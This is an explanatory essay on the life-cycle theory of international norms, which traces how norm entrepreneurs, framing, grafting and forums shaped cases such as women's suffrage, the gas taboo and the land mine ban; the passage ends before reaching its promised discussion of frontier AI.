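# The life cycle of international norms: how norm entrepreneurs establish them, and how far a norm on frontier AI has come

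## What an international norm is and how the life-cycle model works

An international norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for states. For example, armies should not shoot at medics, and governments should let women vote. A state that breaks either rule can expect other states to condemn it, though neither rule was a general standard for states two centuries ago. According to the theory of the norm life cycle, campaigners first persuade a few governments, the standard then spreads quickly from state to state, and eventually people follow it without much thought. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), gave the theory its usual form by drawing a common pattern from existing case studies in several disciplines. By April 2024, the publisher's page for the article listed 3,578 later works that cite it.

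### Norms, habits, laws and interests

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm applies to actors as members of a category, such as states in general, liberal states, European states or doctors. Because the standard is about appropriate behavior, someone who breaks it has done wrong in the eyes of a community. Finnemore and Sikkink call this quality "oughtness" and think it sets norms apart from other rules. They borrow the political scientist James Fearon's general form for social norms, "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". A norm is also a single standard. Sovereignty and slavery are each bundles of norms, and the mix in each bundle has varied a good deal over time, so calling either "a norm" is a little careless.

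*Norms in Law and Economics* quotes the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who noticed that "norm" can mean either what people normally do or what they should do to avoid punishment. Only the second sense implies an obligation. Nobody abroad minds if a government breaks a habit by moving its budget day from spring to autumn, but other countries will criticize a government that shells field hospitals.

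Norms are therefore easiest to detect in what people say when they break them. When Finnemore and Sikkink wrote, the United States was still using land mines in South Korea and kept explaining why it felt compelled to. The explanations showed that it recognized the emerging norm against mines, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. This approach deliberately separates whether a norm exists from whether states comply with it. If changed conduct were the evidence that a norm exists, it would be circular to argue that the norm changed the conduct.

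The approach works worst for the strongest norms, because people don't justify breaking a rule they never think of breaking. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of *International Organization*, the journal that carried their article, which had published exactly one piece on gender or women in its first fifty years. Probably it had not occurred to scholars to write or submit such work; Finnemore and Sikkink do not suggest that editors had knowingly rejected it.

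A law usually has known authors, a written text, set penalties and officials who apply it, but a norm needs none of these. The two overlap heavily, since legislators and diplomats write norms into statutes and treaties, and customary international law consists of norms. Either can also exist alone. A treaty whose breach troubles nobody is law without a norm behind it, and votes for women spread across the world before any international rule required them. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms matter even where a state can enforce its laws, so they are more than a poor substitute for law in a world without a police force. They cite a group of legal scholars at the University of Chicago, who argued that domestic lawmakers fail if they ignore prevailing norms.

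Norms are hardest to distinguish from interests, because the same act can serve both. A norm differs from an interest in always having a community that judges conduct by it. According to *Social Norms and Social Roles* (Sunstein 1996), a person's choice depends on the value of the option itself, the effect on her reputation, and the effect on her view of herself. A norm can change the last two without changing the first, so it works like a tax on some conduct and a subsidy on other conduct. A state that gives up a weapon to protect its good name is following both a norm and its interest. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore think that arguments over whether conduct was "norm-based or interest-based" often miss the point. People who promote norms also try to change how others see their interests. The founders of the Red Cross, for example, had to convince commanders that sparing the wounded was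 compatible with winning the war.

Scholars also sort norms by what they do. A regulative norm orders or limits conduct that would go on without it. Armies, for example, captured enemy surgeons before any norm forbade it. A constitutive norm creates a new actor, interest or kind of action. The rules of sovereignty, for example, turn a government and its territory into a state, which can then sign treaties and send ambassadors. One agreement can contain both kinds. The first Geneva Convention (1864) created a new category by making army medical staff neutrals, and it also set rules for how armies should treat them.

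To explain why actors comply with norms, the literature uses a distinction from James March and Johan Olsen, two theorists of institutions. Under a logic of consequences, an actor compares the likely results of its options and picks the one that best gets it what it wants. Under a logic of appropriateness, it asks what someone in its position is supposed to do in that kind of situation. A minister deciding whether to join a land-mine ban might weigh the military disadvantage of giving up mines against the diplomatic harm of staying out. She might instead reason that a country like hers does not use such weapons. Either line of reasoning can lead her to sign, so an outside observer cannot tell from the signature which one she used. The logic of appropriateness still leaves much room for choice, since duties conflict and someone has to decide which one applies.

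### From moral entrepreneurs to norm cascades

Sociologists and legal scholars used the vocabulary of the life cycle before political scientists adopted it. *We Are All Entrepreneurs Now* (Pozen 2008), a history of the word "entrepreneur" in American scholarship, starts its account of this vocabulary with *Outsiders* (1963) by the sociologist Howard Becker. Becker studied how societies come to treat some people as deviant, with marijuana users as his main case. He argued that someone must first make the rule that the deviant breaks, and he called such people moral entrepreneurs. His typical example was the crusading reformer, fervent and often self-righteous, who is not satisfied until an evil is corrected. He meant the description to fit both campaigners against slavery and campaigners against alcohol.

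Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, carried the figure across borders. He complained that scholars had paid strikingly little attention to how norms emerge and spread in international society, and he examined the worldwide bans on piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered species. His "transnational moral entrepreneurs" are private organizations or individuals who stir up opinion at home and abroad, help to found sister organizations in other countries, and lift their cause above the national interest of their own government. Much of their effort goes into convincing foreign elites that the rule expresses a universal moral sense and is more than the code of one society. (A few years later, as Pozen records, Nadelmann left academia and founded a campaign group for drug-law reform.)

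The term "norm entrepreneur" is usually credited to Sunstein, although Pozen found that the political scientist John Mueller had already used it at a conference in May 1993. Sunstein did explain how norm entrepreneurs bring about change. He argued that many people obey norms they privately dislike because they would lose the approval of others if they dissented openly, which makes the existing order look far more solid than it is. A norm entrepreneur can exploit this by showing her own commitment to change, building a coalition, and making defiance seem less risky or the new conduct more rewarding. As dissent becomes less risky, more people dissent, which lowers the risk further, until a tipping point at which people face disapproval for holding on to the old norm. Sunstein called the growing movement a norm bandwagon and the rapid shift a norm cascade. He thought that the attack on apartheid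 and the fall of Communism had roughly followed this pattern.

In 1998, the year Finnemore and Sikkink published their article, the international lawyer Harold Koh applied the term "norm entrepreneurs" to campaigners for international law. He reserved it for people outside government and called officials who take up their cause "norm sponsors". By Pozen's count, most later writers also apply "norm entrepreneurs" to governments.

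Sunstein used the word "cascade" for a change that spreads through a large population of individuals, many of whom had wanted it all along and only needed to see that others did too. Finnemore and Sikkink borrowed the word to describe change among states, which are few, know one another and can pressure each other individually. In their account, a government may well join a cascade without any hidden wish for the norm, because its peers have come to expect it to.

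### The three stages

Finnemore and Sikkink belong to the constructivist school of international relations, which holds that shared ideas shape what states want and do. By the 1990s constructivists had a good explanation of order, in which common beliefs about proper conduct keep states behaving in much the same ways. They found it harder to explain why states change their behavior. Realists, who explain world politics by power, also struggled with change, but they could at least point to shifts in the balance of power. Constructivists had to explain change by shifts in norms, and nobody had explained in general terms how such shifts happen. The life cycle was an attempt to do so.

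The model divides a norm's life cycle into emergence, cascade and internalization. Emergence gives way to cascade at a tipping point, when enough states have adopted the norm (roughly a third in the known cases), including some whose support is essential to it. Each stage involves different actors, motives and ways of influencing others.

| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
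| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working from an organizational platform | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted the norm, international organizations, networks of campaigners | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialization: praise and censure, backed by rewards and sanctions |
| Internalization | Professions and state bureaucracies | Little conscious motive, since compliance has become almost automatic | Habit, repetition and professional training |

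The middle row lists the motives of states that give in to pressure to adopt the norm. Their governments want others to regard them as legitimate, want to belong, and want to think well of themselves. They may want these things even if no one has convinced them that the norm is right. This is a large change from the first stage, in which campaigners have to persuade governments.

Dividing the process into stages also resolves some of the dispute over the two logics of action. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that whether researchers see actors as choosing to follow norms or following them from habit often depends on which stage they are studying. In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs calculate carefully how to change what other people want, which Finnemore and Sikkink call "strategic social construction". Appeals to what is appropriate explain little at this point, because people still disagree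 about what is appropriate. By the third stage, it is calculation that explains little, and it makes little sense to ask, for example, what a government gains by not reintroducing slavery.

Finnemore and Sikkink developed the model by induction, and they illustrate it mainly with examples from women's rights and the laws of war. As support, they could cite American legal theorists, quantitative sociologists and scholars of international relations, who had each found the same pattern independently. But they concede that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one would. The model describes a sequence that a number of successful norms went through, and later critics have objected that real norms seldom progress so neatly.

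### Women's suffrage

Women's suffrage is Finnemore and Sikkink's leading example. It is a hard case because no state had an obvious interest in promoting it abroad, and it conflicted with firmly held beliefs at home about the role of women.

They date the start of emergence to 1848, when a convention at Seneca Falls in New York State met to demand rights for women. For the next half-century, campaigners worked within their own countries, led by Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony in the United States and by Millicent Garrett Fawcett and later Emmeline Pankhurst in Britain. Campaigners had to persuade women as well as men, since most women in the world did not at first think they needed the vote. Some suffragettes deliberately broke accepted standards of conduct by chaining themselves to fences, smashing the windows of government buildings, refusing to pay taxes and going on hunger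 strike. An international campaign began only in 1904, when advocates founded an international suffrage association, and even then there were three or four overlapping campaigns, coordinated to varying degrees.

Finnemore and Sikkink rely on a 1997 statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan of when each country gave women the vote. In its data, twenty states had done so by 1930, and some forty-eight more did in the next twenty years. From 1890, when the period of early adoption began, to 1930, the average pace was one state every two years. Over the next twenty years, it was more than two states a year.

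The causes of women's suffrage changed along with the pace of its adoption, and this change is better evidence for the model than the acceleration, which could have many explanations. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, and Western countries with strong women's movements were the most likely to do it. After 1930, influence from abroad mattered far more than domestic pressure, and governments granted the vote even where no domestic movement was asking for it. One would expect this shift if states had begun to treat votes for women as part of being a proper state.

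The order of adoption suggests that great powers did not impose the norm on everyone else, since New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it first and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. International law does not seem to have driven the spread either. Latin America had an official body to promote the norm from 1928, the Inter-American Commission of Women, but the norm spread in much the same way in regions without one. The Second World War is harder to rule out as a cause, because it fell within the two decades after 1930 and Finnemore and Sikkink list great wars among the events that lead states to look for new norms. Simple counts of adopting states cannot show how much of the rush to adopt was due to the war and how much to the example of other states.

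Norms move through these stages at different speeds. The norm of women's suffrage took more than eighty years to emerge and about forty more to cascade, while the norm on violence against women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty. Finnemore and Sikkink hypothesize that norms were changing faster by the late twentieth century, partly because communications had improved and the international organizations in which to negotiate norms had grown.

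Finnemore and Sikkink say that norms do not inevitably complete the life cycle, and that many emergent norms never reach a tipping point. For example, many of the people who organized for women's suffrage also built a powerful international campaign against alcohol, but it never won over enough states to reach that point.

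## Stating the norm and tying it to accepted prohibitions

A campaigner for a new international norm first has to decide what conduct it prohibits, for whom and in what circumstances. Fearon's formula, in which good people do not do X in situations A, B and C, has a blank for each decision. The ban on gas shells that states adopted at The Hague in 1899 shows how much these choices can matter. According to HistoryNet, it covered projectiles "the only object of which" was to spread asphyxiating gases. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, a study of the taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons, add that it bound only the states that had joined it, and only in wars between them. It lapsed as soon as an outside state entered the fighting. When the German army began to use chlorine in the First World War, it released the gas from cylinders in the trenches rather than from projectiles,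 so on a literal reading the attack fell outside the ban.

### Clear rules and vague ones

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, scholars who study how norms are worded argue that clear, specific norms work better than ambiguous, complex ones. States can censure a government together only if they agree that it broke the norm. A clear norm helps them agree quickly and leaves the accused government less room to describe its conduct as something else. Women's suffrage had this advantage, since anybody could find out whether a country let women vote.

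The Brussels Declaration of 1874, an early attempt to write down the laws of war, included a specific rule against "poison or poisoned weapons" and a vague one against arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering" (quoted in *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*). An army that poisons its bullets has plainly broken the first rule. To apply the second, someone has to judge how much suffering a weapon causes and how much of it was necessary, and armies tend to judge their own weapons leniently. Germany, for example, defended its chlorine attacks by arguing that gas was no more cruel than blowing soldiers to bits with guns and howitzers.

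The rule on gas could easily have depended on circumstances. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended that states treat gas like any other weapon and forbid it only against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a ban on any first use, although he would have settled for less if opposition had been stiff. An article by The American Legion (2013) notes that in this period any use of gas caused controversy, even against enemy soldiers, while people condemned other weapons only for certain uses, such as attacks on civilians or the shipwrecked. To tell whether an army has broken a ban on first use, an observer needs to know only whether it used gas first, whereas the experts' rule would also have required knowing who was in the target area and what the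 gunners were aiming at.

Drafters still have a reason to choose vague wording, because it lets governments that disagree sign the same text. But each government then agrees only to its own reading of the text. A government that intends to change nothing can sign as easily as one that intends to change a great deal, so campaigners can no longer tell from the number of signatures how much support they have. The disagreement that governments avoided at the conference returns when one of them is first accused of a breach. Vague texts also encourage shallow adoption, in which a state formally accepts a norm without changing its conduct.

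Precise rules can also leave gaps, as the chlorine cylinders showed. A rule about projectiles covers only projectiles, whereas a general rule against unnecessary suffering can cover weapons that nobody has invented yet. Precision does not always deter states from signing, however. In 1899 no army had gas shells yet, and delegates accepted the ban on them largely because they did not expect it to matter much. How much clarity helps a norm succeed is also unclear. Finnemore and Sikkink list the effect among hypotheses for future research, and wide acceptance could partly explain clarity, since a norm that many states already accept is easier to put into exact words.

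### Which norms travel best

Some causes may spread more easily than others, however well campaigners word them. In a 1998 book on transnational campaigns, Margaret Keck and Sikkink argued that two kinds of norm are particularly effective across cultures. One kind protects vulnerable or "innocent" people from bodily harm, especially where the causal chain from act to harm is short. The other demands legal equality of opportunity. Keck and Sikkink accept that cultures interpret bodily harm differently, but they think norms against it appeal to ideas of human dignity that most cultures share. Finnemore and Sikkink prefer this claim to the broader suggestion by some sociologists that norms do well if they fit with liberalism and capitalism. They find that suggestion too vague to be useful, because many norms fit with both and some of those norms conflict with each other.

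The claim fits several well-known cases. The campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, whereas the temperance campaign failed. Campaigners against land mines used graphic images of injuries to mobilize support, and their norm spread unusually fast. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest the claim might also explain why norms against smoking and drinking suddenly became stronger once the public learned about second-hand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome. So whether a cause meets Keck and Sikkink's conditions depends partly on what the public knows, which campaigners can change.

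The political scientist Richard Price argues instead that gas is no more terrible than many weapons that states regard as legitimate, so its horror cannot explain why they singled it out. He and Nina Tannenwald ask why states should have feared retaliation with gas more than incendiary bombing or submarine attacks on civilian ships. They also point out that gas was easier to defend against than any other recent innovation in offensive warfare at the time.

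Other scholars trace the taboo to the nature of the weapon. *Poison weapons taboo* describes another political scientist Michael Mandelbaum's suggestion that humans may have evolved an aversion to toxic substances because it helped them survive, and that this aversion also discouraged them from using poison as a weapon. Price and Tannenwald find this implausible, and the early debates over gas do not fit it well. When the US Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against gas warfare, Senator David Reed complained that it would force American soldiers to blow up or bayonet enemies whom they could otherwise have blinded for an hour and disarmed. He seems to have felt no instinctive horror of gas, though one senator's reaction is weak evidence about humans in general.

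Price's argument is partly compatible with Keck and Sikkink's because they answer different questions. Keck and Sikkink explain what makes a cause easier to promote, while Price asks why one weapon out of many became taboo. Opponents of gas could cite the injuries it caused, but opponents of high explosives could cite injuries that made just as strong a case. The gas ban also fits Keck and Sikkink's claim imperfectly, since it protects armed soldiers as well as civilians. The experts in Washington proposed protecting only noncombatants, which fits the claim much better, but the conference rejected their proposal.

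### Framing

Framing means naming and describing an issue so that an audience sees it as a wrong to be put right. The audience usually already sees the issue differently. The founders of the Red Cross, for example, faced commanders who regarded captured army surgeons and their supplies as spoils of war.

A frame succeeds when it connects with what people already believe and they start to use it themselves. *How Ideas Spread* (Acharya 2004), a study of how norms reach Southeast Asia, gives the example of the American campaign against apartheid. Campaigners presented apartheid as a question of racial equality, which Americans knew from their own arguments over civil rights, so a norm about a distant country looked like a local one.

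Campaigners do not fully control the frame, and sometimes their opponents help them. After the First World War, the chemical industry in Britain and the United States wanted protective tariffs, and the military departments responsible for gas wanted to survive. Their lobbies therefore spread wildly exaggerated accounts of what gas would do in a future war. Opponents of gas warfare were spreading the same fears for the opposite reason, so for a long time nobody contradicted them. The lobbies wanted their countries to prepare for gas warfare, but the scare led to new efforts to ban it. Price and Tannenwald think that without the scare, a ban might not have been on the international agenda.

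### Grafting gas onto poison

Grafting means presenting a new norm as an extension of an accepted prohibition. Lawyers do something similar when they argue from precedent, since a legal claim is more persuasive if it fits the existing rules. The economist Robert Sugden similarly thinks that conventions spread best when people can easily extend them by analogy. But the connection between an old norm and a new one is often not obvious, and someone has to argue for it.

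Grafting begins with finding a prohibition that the audience already accepts. The ban on poison suited opponents of gas because it was old and soldiers respected it. France and a German power agreed not to use poisoned bullets in 1675, and states repeated the ban on poison in 1874 and in the Hague Convention of 1899. *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (Moon, 2008) found that the ban is widely accepted in military manuals as part of what distinguishes soldiers from criminals. In Moon's account, using poison is a crime especially because it is treacherous and invisible.

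Norm entrepreneurs next argue that the new case resembles the old one. Gas, like poison, kills through its effect inside the body and needs no blow or wound. But the resemblance is incomplete, because a poisoner works in secret, while an army that sends a cloud of chlorine across a battlefield attacks fairly openly. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* records that states dealt with gas in a separate declaration in 1899, which suggests they did not think the ban on poison obviously covered it.

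Finally, others have to repeat the connection until people accept it without argument. Governments did this for gas through a series of treaties, each referring to earlier bans. The Treaty of Versailles cited the earlier ban when it forbade Germany to have gas. Delegates in Washington accepted Hughes's ban partly because they believed it only reaffirmed the Hague and Versailles texts. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. So governments could keep describing the ban as an old one, even though both sides had used gas in the war.

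People now associate gas with poison so readily that they can read a ban on gas into texts that do not contain one. The Carnegie Council's history says that the Brussels Declaration of 1874 prohibited poison gas as well as poison, but the relevant clause mentions only "poison or poisoned weapons".

It is hard to say how much grafting contributed to the taboo. Finnemore and Sikkink report that Price considers the association with poison important for sustaining the ban, which is a weaker claim than saying it created the ban. Price and Tannenwald also give chance a large role, as when delegates agreed to the 1899 declaration because they thought it unimportant. An essay on the history website Bunk credits moral argument, repeated agreements and fortunate timing, but suggests that the tradition of not using gas may have mattered most. That tradition took time to form, since states broke the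 taboo more often than they honored it in its early years.

### From "circumcision" to "mutilation"

According to Keck and Sikkink, opponents of cutting girls' genitals at first made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because the name suggested it was like male circumcision, a custom that many societies value.

Activists responded by replacing "circumcision" with "mutilation", which removed the favorable comparison and described the practice as an injury. They also campaigned against it as a form of "violence against women", which connected it to better-established human rights norms. This made it harder for governments to dismiss the practice as custom. The issue then resonated much more strongly, and the campaign gained supporters.

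The campaign against cutting girls' genitals did better after activists renamed the practice. The content of the cause cannot explain this, because the practice does direct bodily harm to vulnerable people and so met Keck and Sikkink's conditions under either name. The new name probably helped, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the wider movement against violence against women, which might have strengthened the campaign anyway.

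### Localization

Acharya objects that theories of framing and grafting give too little credit to the people who receive a norm. In these accounts, outsiders usually do the framing and grafting, and researchers tend to treat local resistance as illegitimate, even though local beliefs may belong to a legitimate local order. He proposes localization, in which local actors reshape a foreign norm to fit their beliefs and practices. This can change the norm's content, whereas framing and grafting mainly change how people present it.

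He took the idea from historians of Southeast Asia. Some of them argued that Indian ideas about kingship spread to the region more because local rulers sought them out than because of conquest or trade. The Hindu idea of a universal sovereign increased a ruler's authority, and rulers could adopt it without giving up the older belief in their own innate spiritual energy.

In Acharya's account, modern norms go through a similar process. Local actors often resist a foreign norm at first because they doubt its usefulness or fear that it will undermine their institutions. Some may later decide that it could strengthen those institutions and present it to their society that way. They connect it to existing norms and "prune" the parts that do not fit. If this works, new practices develop that still show local influence, and local norms may gain recognition abroad. Acharya thinks localization is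 most likely when people see their existing norms as sound but inadequate to new problems. It also requires credible local advocates who are not seen as agents of foreigners. In the Soviet Union, for example, supporters of "non-provocative defense", a norm of arming only in ways that do not threaten others, revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history to avoid seeming to borrow from the West.

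Acharya's main evidence comes from comparing two proposals made to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One drew on the European idea of "common security", which its advocates renamed "cooperative security" for the region. After some dispute, ASEAN set up formal security talks among its members, became more open to a role for outside powers, and took a central role in a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The other proposal, "flexible engagement", drew on ideas of humanitarian intervention and support for democracy. It would have loosened ASEAN's norm against interfering in members' internal affairs, and it produced only some weak policy instruments. Acharya concludes that local actors could fit cooperative security, but not flexible engagement, into ASEAN's existing norms.

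The comparison is helpful because both proposals went to the same organization in the same decade, but it does not rule out the simpler explanation that governments had more to lose from flexible engagement. Security talks had few drawbacks for them, while a right for neighbors to comment on their domestic affairs could have threatened their hold on power. Researchers have continued to apply the concept to the region. For example, *Localization and mimetic adoption in norm diffusion* (Putra, 2023) used it to study how ASEAN adjusted global norms to local concerns in its Indo-Pacific policy.

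Localization also partly conflicts with the advice to keep a norm clear and specific. The more exactly a text states what is forbidden, the less room local actors have to adapt it. If they adapt it, countries may adopt different versions of the norm, and outsiders will find it harder to say who has broken it. Acharya requires that pruning leave a norm's core attributes intact, but people can disagree about which attributes those are.

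### Frames and analogies that backfire

An analogy is unlikely to persuade people who can think of a closer one. German officials compared gas with artillery, which is at least as good a comparison as poison if the question is how much soldiers suffer. Advocates of flexible engagement, who also spoke of "constructive intervention", had a harder problem because any intervention was close to the opposite of ASEAN's existing norm.

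A frame can also offend the people it is meant to persuade. Keck and Sikkink compare the campaign against foot-binding in China around 1900 with attempts to ban female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s. Chinese reformers already wanted to improve women's position as part of strengthening the nation, and the campaign added moral force to their program. Kenyan nationalists regarded female circumcision as integral to their culture and identity, so they saw a ban as an attack on both, and the attempts failed.

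The ban on gas had a related weakness, because its supporters associated it with the conduct of "civilized" nations. This made it harder for advanced states to use gas against each other but gave them an excuse to use it on others. When Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–1936, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. In 1988, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, reversed this idea to defend his own country's use of gas, saying that people who lived on a civilized and peaceful continent saw the matter differently.

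Campaigners who tie a new norm to an accepted prohibition may also take on the disputes about that prohibition. Industrialized countries grouped chemical weapons with nuclear ones as "weapons of mass destruction" to stop both from spreading in the developing world. Several Arab governments accepted the category and asked why it did not apply equally to Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal and to the weapons of the Western powers. They opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession of chemical weapons as well as their use, arguing that states should eliminate all weapons of mass destruction. Price and Tannenwald do not think this weakened the norm against using gas, because these governments were mostly trying to extend the list of unacceptable weapons. But supporters of the convention also had to deal with the dispute over nuclear weapons.

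## Finding an organization and a forum to promote the norm

Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman, reached the battlefield of Solferino in northern Italy in 1859 and found thousands of wounded soldiers with almost nobody to care for them. Three years later he published a book proposing that each country train volunteers to nurse the wounded and that governments agree to protect them. Many readers admired it, but Dunant could not bring governments together himself. In 1863, a Geneva charity set up a committee of five, including Dunant, to pursue his proposals. The committee, which became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gathered experts from across Europe that autumn. Only a government could call a treaty conference, and in 1864 the Swiss government called the one that adopted the first Geneva Convention.

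Finnemore and Sikkink credit the resulting norm to "the efforts of one man", which seems too generous because Dunant needed so much help from the committee and the Swiss. His helpers also changed what he had asked for. The convention protected army medical staff and local people who took in the wounded, but it did not mention the volunteer societies at the center of his plan.

### What each platform supplies

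Finnemore and Sikkink argue that everyone who promotes a norm internationally needs an organizational platform, meaning a body they can act from. The choice of platform affects what campaigners can do and what they end up asking for.

Some campaigners set up a group to promote their norm, as Dunant's supporters did. Greenpeace is another such group, as is TransAfrica, an American organization that campaigned against apartheid. Such a group can work on its cause full-time and build a reputation for reliable information. But it has no vote in treaty negotiations and usually little money, so it depends on donors and the press. It therefore has a reason to favor causes with identifiable victims and demands that can be stated in a sentence.

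Groups in different countries often join with sympathetic officials, journalists and researchers in a transnational network. Keck and Sikkink (1998), in *Activists beyond Borders*, argue that these networks give citizens more access to international politics and a stronger voice in it, as well as resources for campaigns at home. A network can rarely force a powerful state to do anything, so it has to persuade, which requires information and a way to reach the media and decision makers. Its members must also agree on a common demand, which tends to be narrower than what many of them want. Occasionally a network can bypass governments, as when environmental campaigners put pressure directly on McDonald's over its foam hamburger boxes.

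Norm entrepreneurs can also work from inside an international organization set up for other purposes, such as the United Nations or the World Bank. These bodies have staff, money, and leverage over poor states that need their help. But their other purposes affect which norms they promote. The International Labour Organization, in which unions and employers sit alongside governments, promotes different norms than one would expect from governments alone. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about meeting basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the benefits.

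A sympathetic government can convene a conference, propose a text, vote on it and ask its allies for favors, none of which a campaign group can do. In return, campaigners usually have to accept a text that the government can persuade its own military and other governments to support. They also risk the next election bringing in ministers who do not care about the cause.

### The boomerang pattern

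Activists whose own government ignores them can sometimes influence it through allies abroad, which Keck and Sikkink call the boomerang pattern. As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarizes it, the activists ask international campaign groups for help, and these groups get foreign governments or international institutions to pressure the activists' government.

Argentina in the late 1970s is a standard example. After the military seized power in 1976, its forces abducted and killed thousands of people, and relatives who went to the courts learned almost nothing. Argentine activists and exiles passed testimony to Amnesty International, which sent a mission and published a report. The United States cut military aid. In 1978 it held up financing for a large export deal until the junta agreed to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visit. Disappearances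 declined around this time. Foreign pressure probably contributed, but by then the junta had crushed most of the armed opposition, so it might have killed fewer people anyway.

The pattern requires foreign allies with leverage over the government concerned. The United States had leverage over Argentina because Argentina wanted American weapons and credit. Activists in a great power would struggle to find an outsider with comparable leverage over their own government. The foreign allies also decide which parts of a complaint to pass on.

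*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes the reverse of a boomerang campaign, in which international groups that cannot get a policy changed at the international level bring in local activists. From outside, the two can look much alike, since both feature local people and foreign organizations making the same demand. But we usually assume that a boomerang campaign represents local interests and answers to local people, and this assumption is less safe if the foreign organizations chose the demand first.

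### Why networks adopt some causes and ignore others

Large campaign groups get far more requests for help than they can meet. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), the political scientist Clifford Bob therefore describes the relationship as a market, in which local movements are sellers competing for the attention of a few buyers. He compared movements that won foreign support with similar ones that did not. In Mexico, for example, he compared the Zapatistas with the Popular Revolutionary Army, another guerrilla group of the 1990s, which attracted little sympathy abroad.

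Bob's other main case is the Ogoni, a small minority in Nigeria's oil-producing delta. Their leaders, among them the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, first sought political autonomy and a larger share of the oil revenue. When they approached international organizations in the early 1990s, they mostly met with polite refusals. They did better after they put more emphasis on pollution by the oil company Shell. This gave environmental groups a reason to help, but it also meant that foreigners heard more about oil spills than about autonomy. When the Nigerian government responded to Ogoni protests with violence, human rights groups joined in too. The Ogoni had serious grievances throughout, so need alone cannot explain when help arrived. Bob concludes that movements succeed abroad largely by matching their cause to the concerns of potential supporters.

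While Bob looks mainly at the sellers, the political scientist Charli Carpenter studied the buyers, particularly the best-connected organizations in a network, which she and others call gatekeepers. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) notes that at least as many weapons have escaped campaigners' attention as have been banned after a campaign. She compares land mines and blinding lasers, which states had restricted or banned, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which the leading organizations were then neglecting. Depleted uranium is a dense metal used in armor-piercing shells, and critics say it harms the health of people living in former war zones. Activists against it already had an international coalition, so a coalition was evidently not enough. Carpenter argues that what mattered was whether organizations at the center of the wider disarmament network, such as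 the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, took up the issue.

She and three colleagues then asked practitioners how they choose issues. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), they held focus groups with people who worked on human security, a field that covers threats to individuals such as war and abuse. The participants mentioned the qualities of the person promoting an issue, the qualities of the organization that might adopt it, and the political climate. But when they assessed specific proposals, they talked much more consistently about the nature of the issue and about relations among organizations in the network. These two factors are hard to separate, because an issue looks more serious once a respected organization has endorsed it. Focus groups also have a weakness, since people may give reasons that sound better than their real ones.

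Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* follows three campaigns as they sought such endorsements. According to her summary on Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, their goals were "amends" for civilians harmed by lawful military operations, a ban on autonomous weapons, and an end to infant male circumcision. Human rights organizations largely declined to campaign against circumcision, although its opponents, like opponents of cutting girls' genitals, could point to bodily harm to children. Doing so would have put these organizations at odds with religious communities and with health agencies that promote circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV.

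Autonomous weapons come close to testing Carpenter's argument, because their status changed after her 2011 article. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and his colleagues had called for a ban since 2007, with little effect on the large humanitarian organizations. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report on the subject, and by April 2013 there was an international campaign. Carpenter points out in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that this was an odd choice, because few members of the public had heard of these weapons, which did not yet exist, while remotely piloted drones were already controversial. The choice makes more sense if gatekeepers set the agenda than if public concern does.

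The timing is not conclusive, though, because Human Rights Watch presumably prefers causes it expects to do well, so its decision may partly have been a sign that the issue was ready. Individuals also mattered. Jody Williams, who had coordinated the campaign against land mines, co-founded the campaign against autonomous weapons, and she already knew how to get a hearing from organizations and diplomats.

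### Land mines: leaving the consensus forum

Once campaigners have a platform, they usually need a forum where states can write the norm down. Finnemore and Sikkink think most norms have to become part of specific international rules and organizations before they can spread quickly, although women's suffrage did not need to. Written rules make a norm clearer and can give states procedures for responding to a breach together. Forums reach decisions in very different ways, which affects the rules they produce.

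Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. One of them was Human Rights Watch, so the campaign had a gatekeeper from the start. Its natural forum was the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this treaty is meant to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The CCW already had a protocol on mines, which states met to revise in 1995 and 1996.

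The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The revised protocol of May 1996 required, among other things, that anti-personnel mines be detectable, but it let armies keep using them. This seriously disappointed campaigners who wanted a ban.

Canada then invited governments that favored a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. At the close, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria drafted a text, and a small group of governments worked closely with the campaign to win over others. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that had endorsed the goal of a ban could take full part, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so governments that opposed a ban could argue for changes but could not block the treaty.

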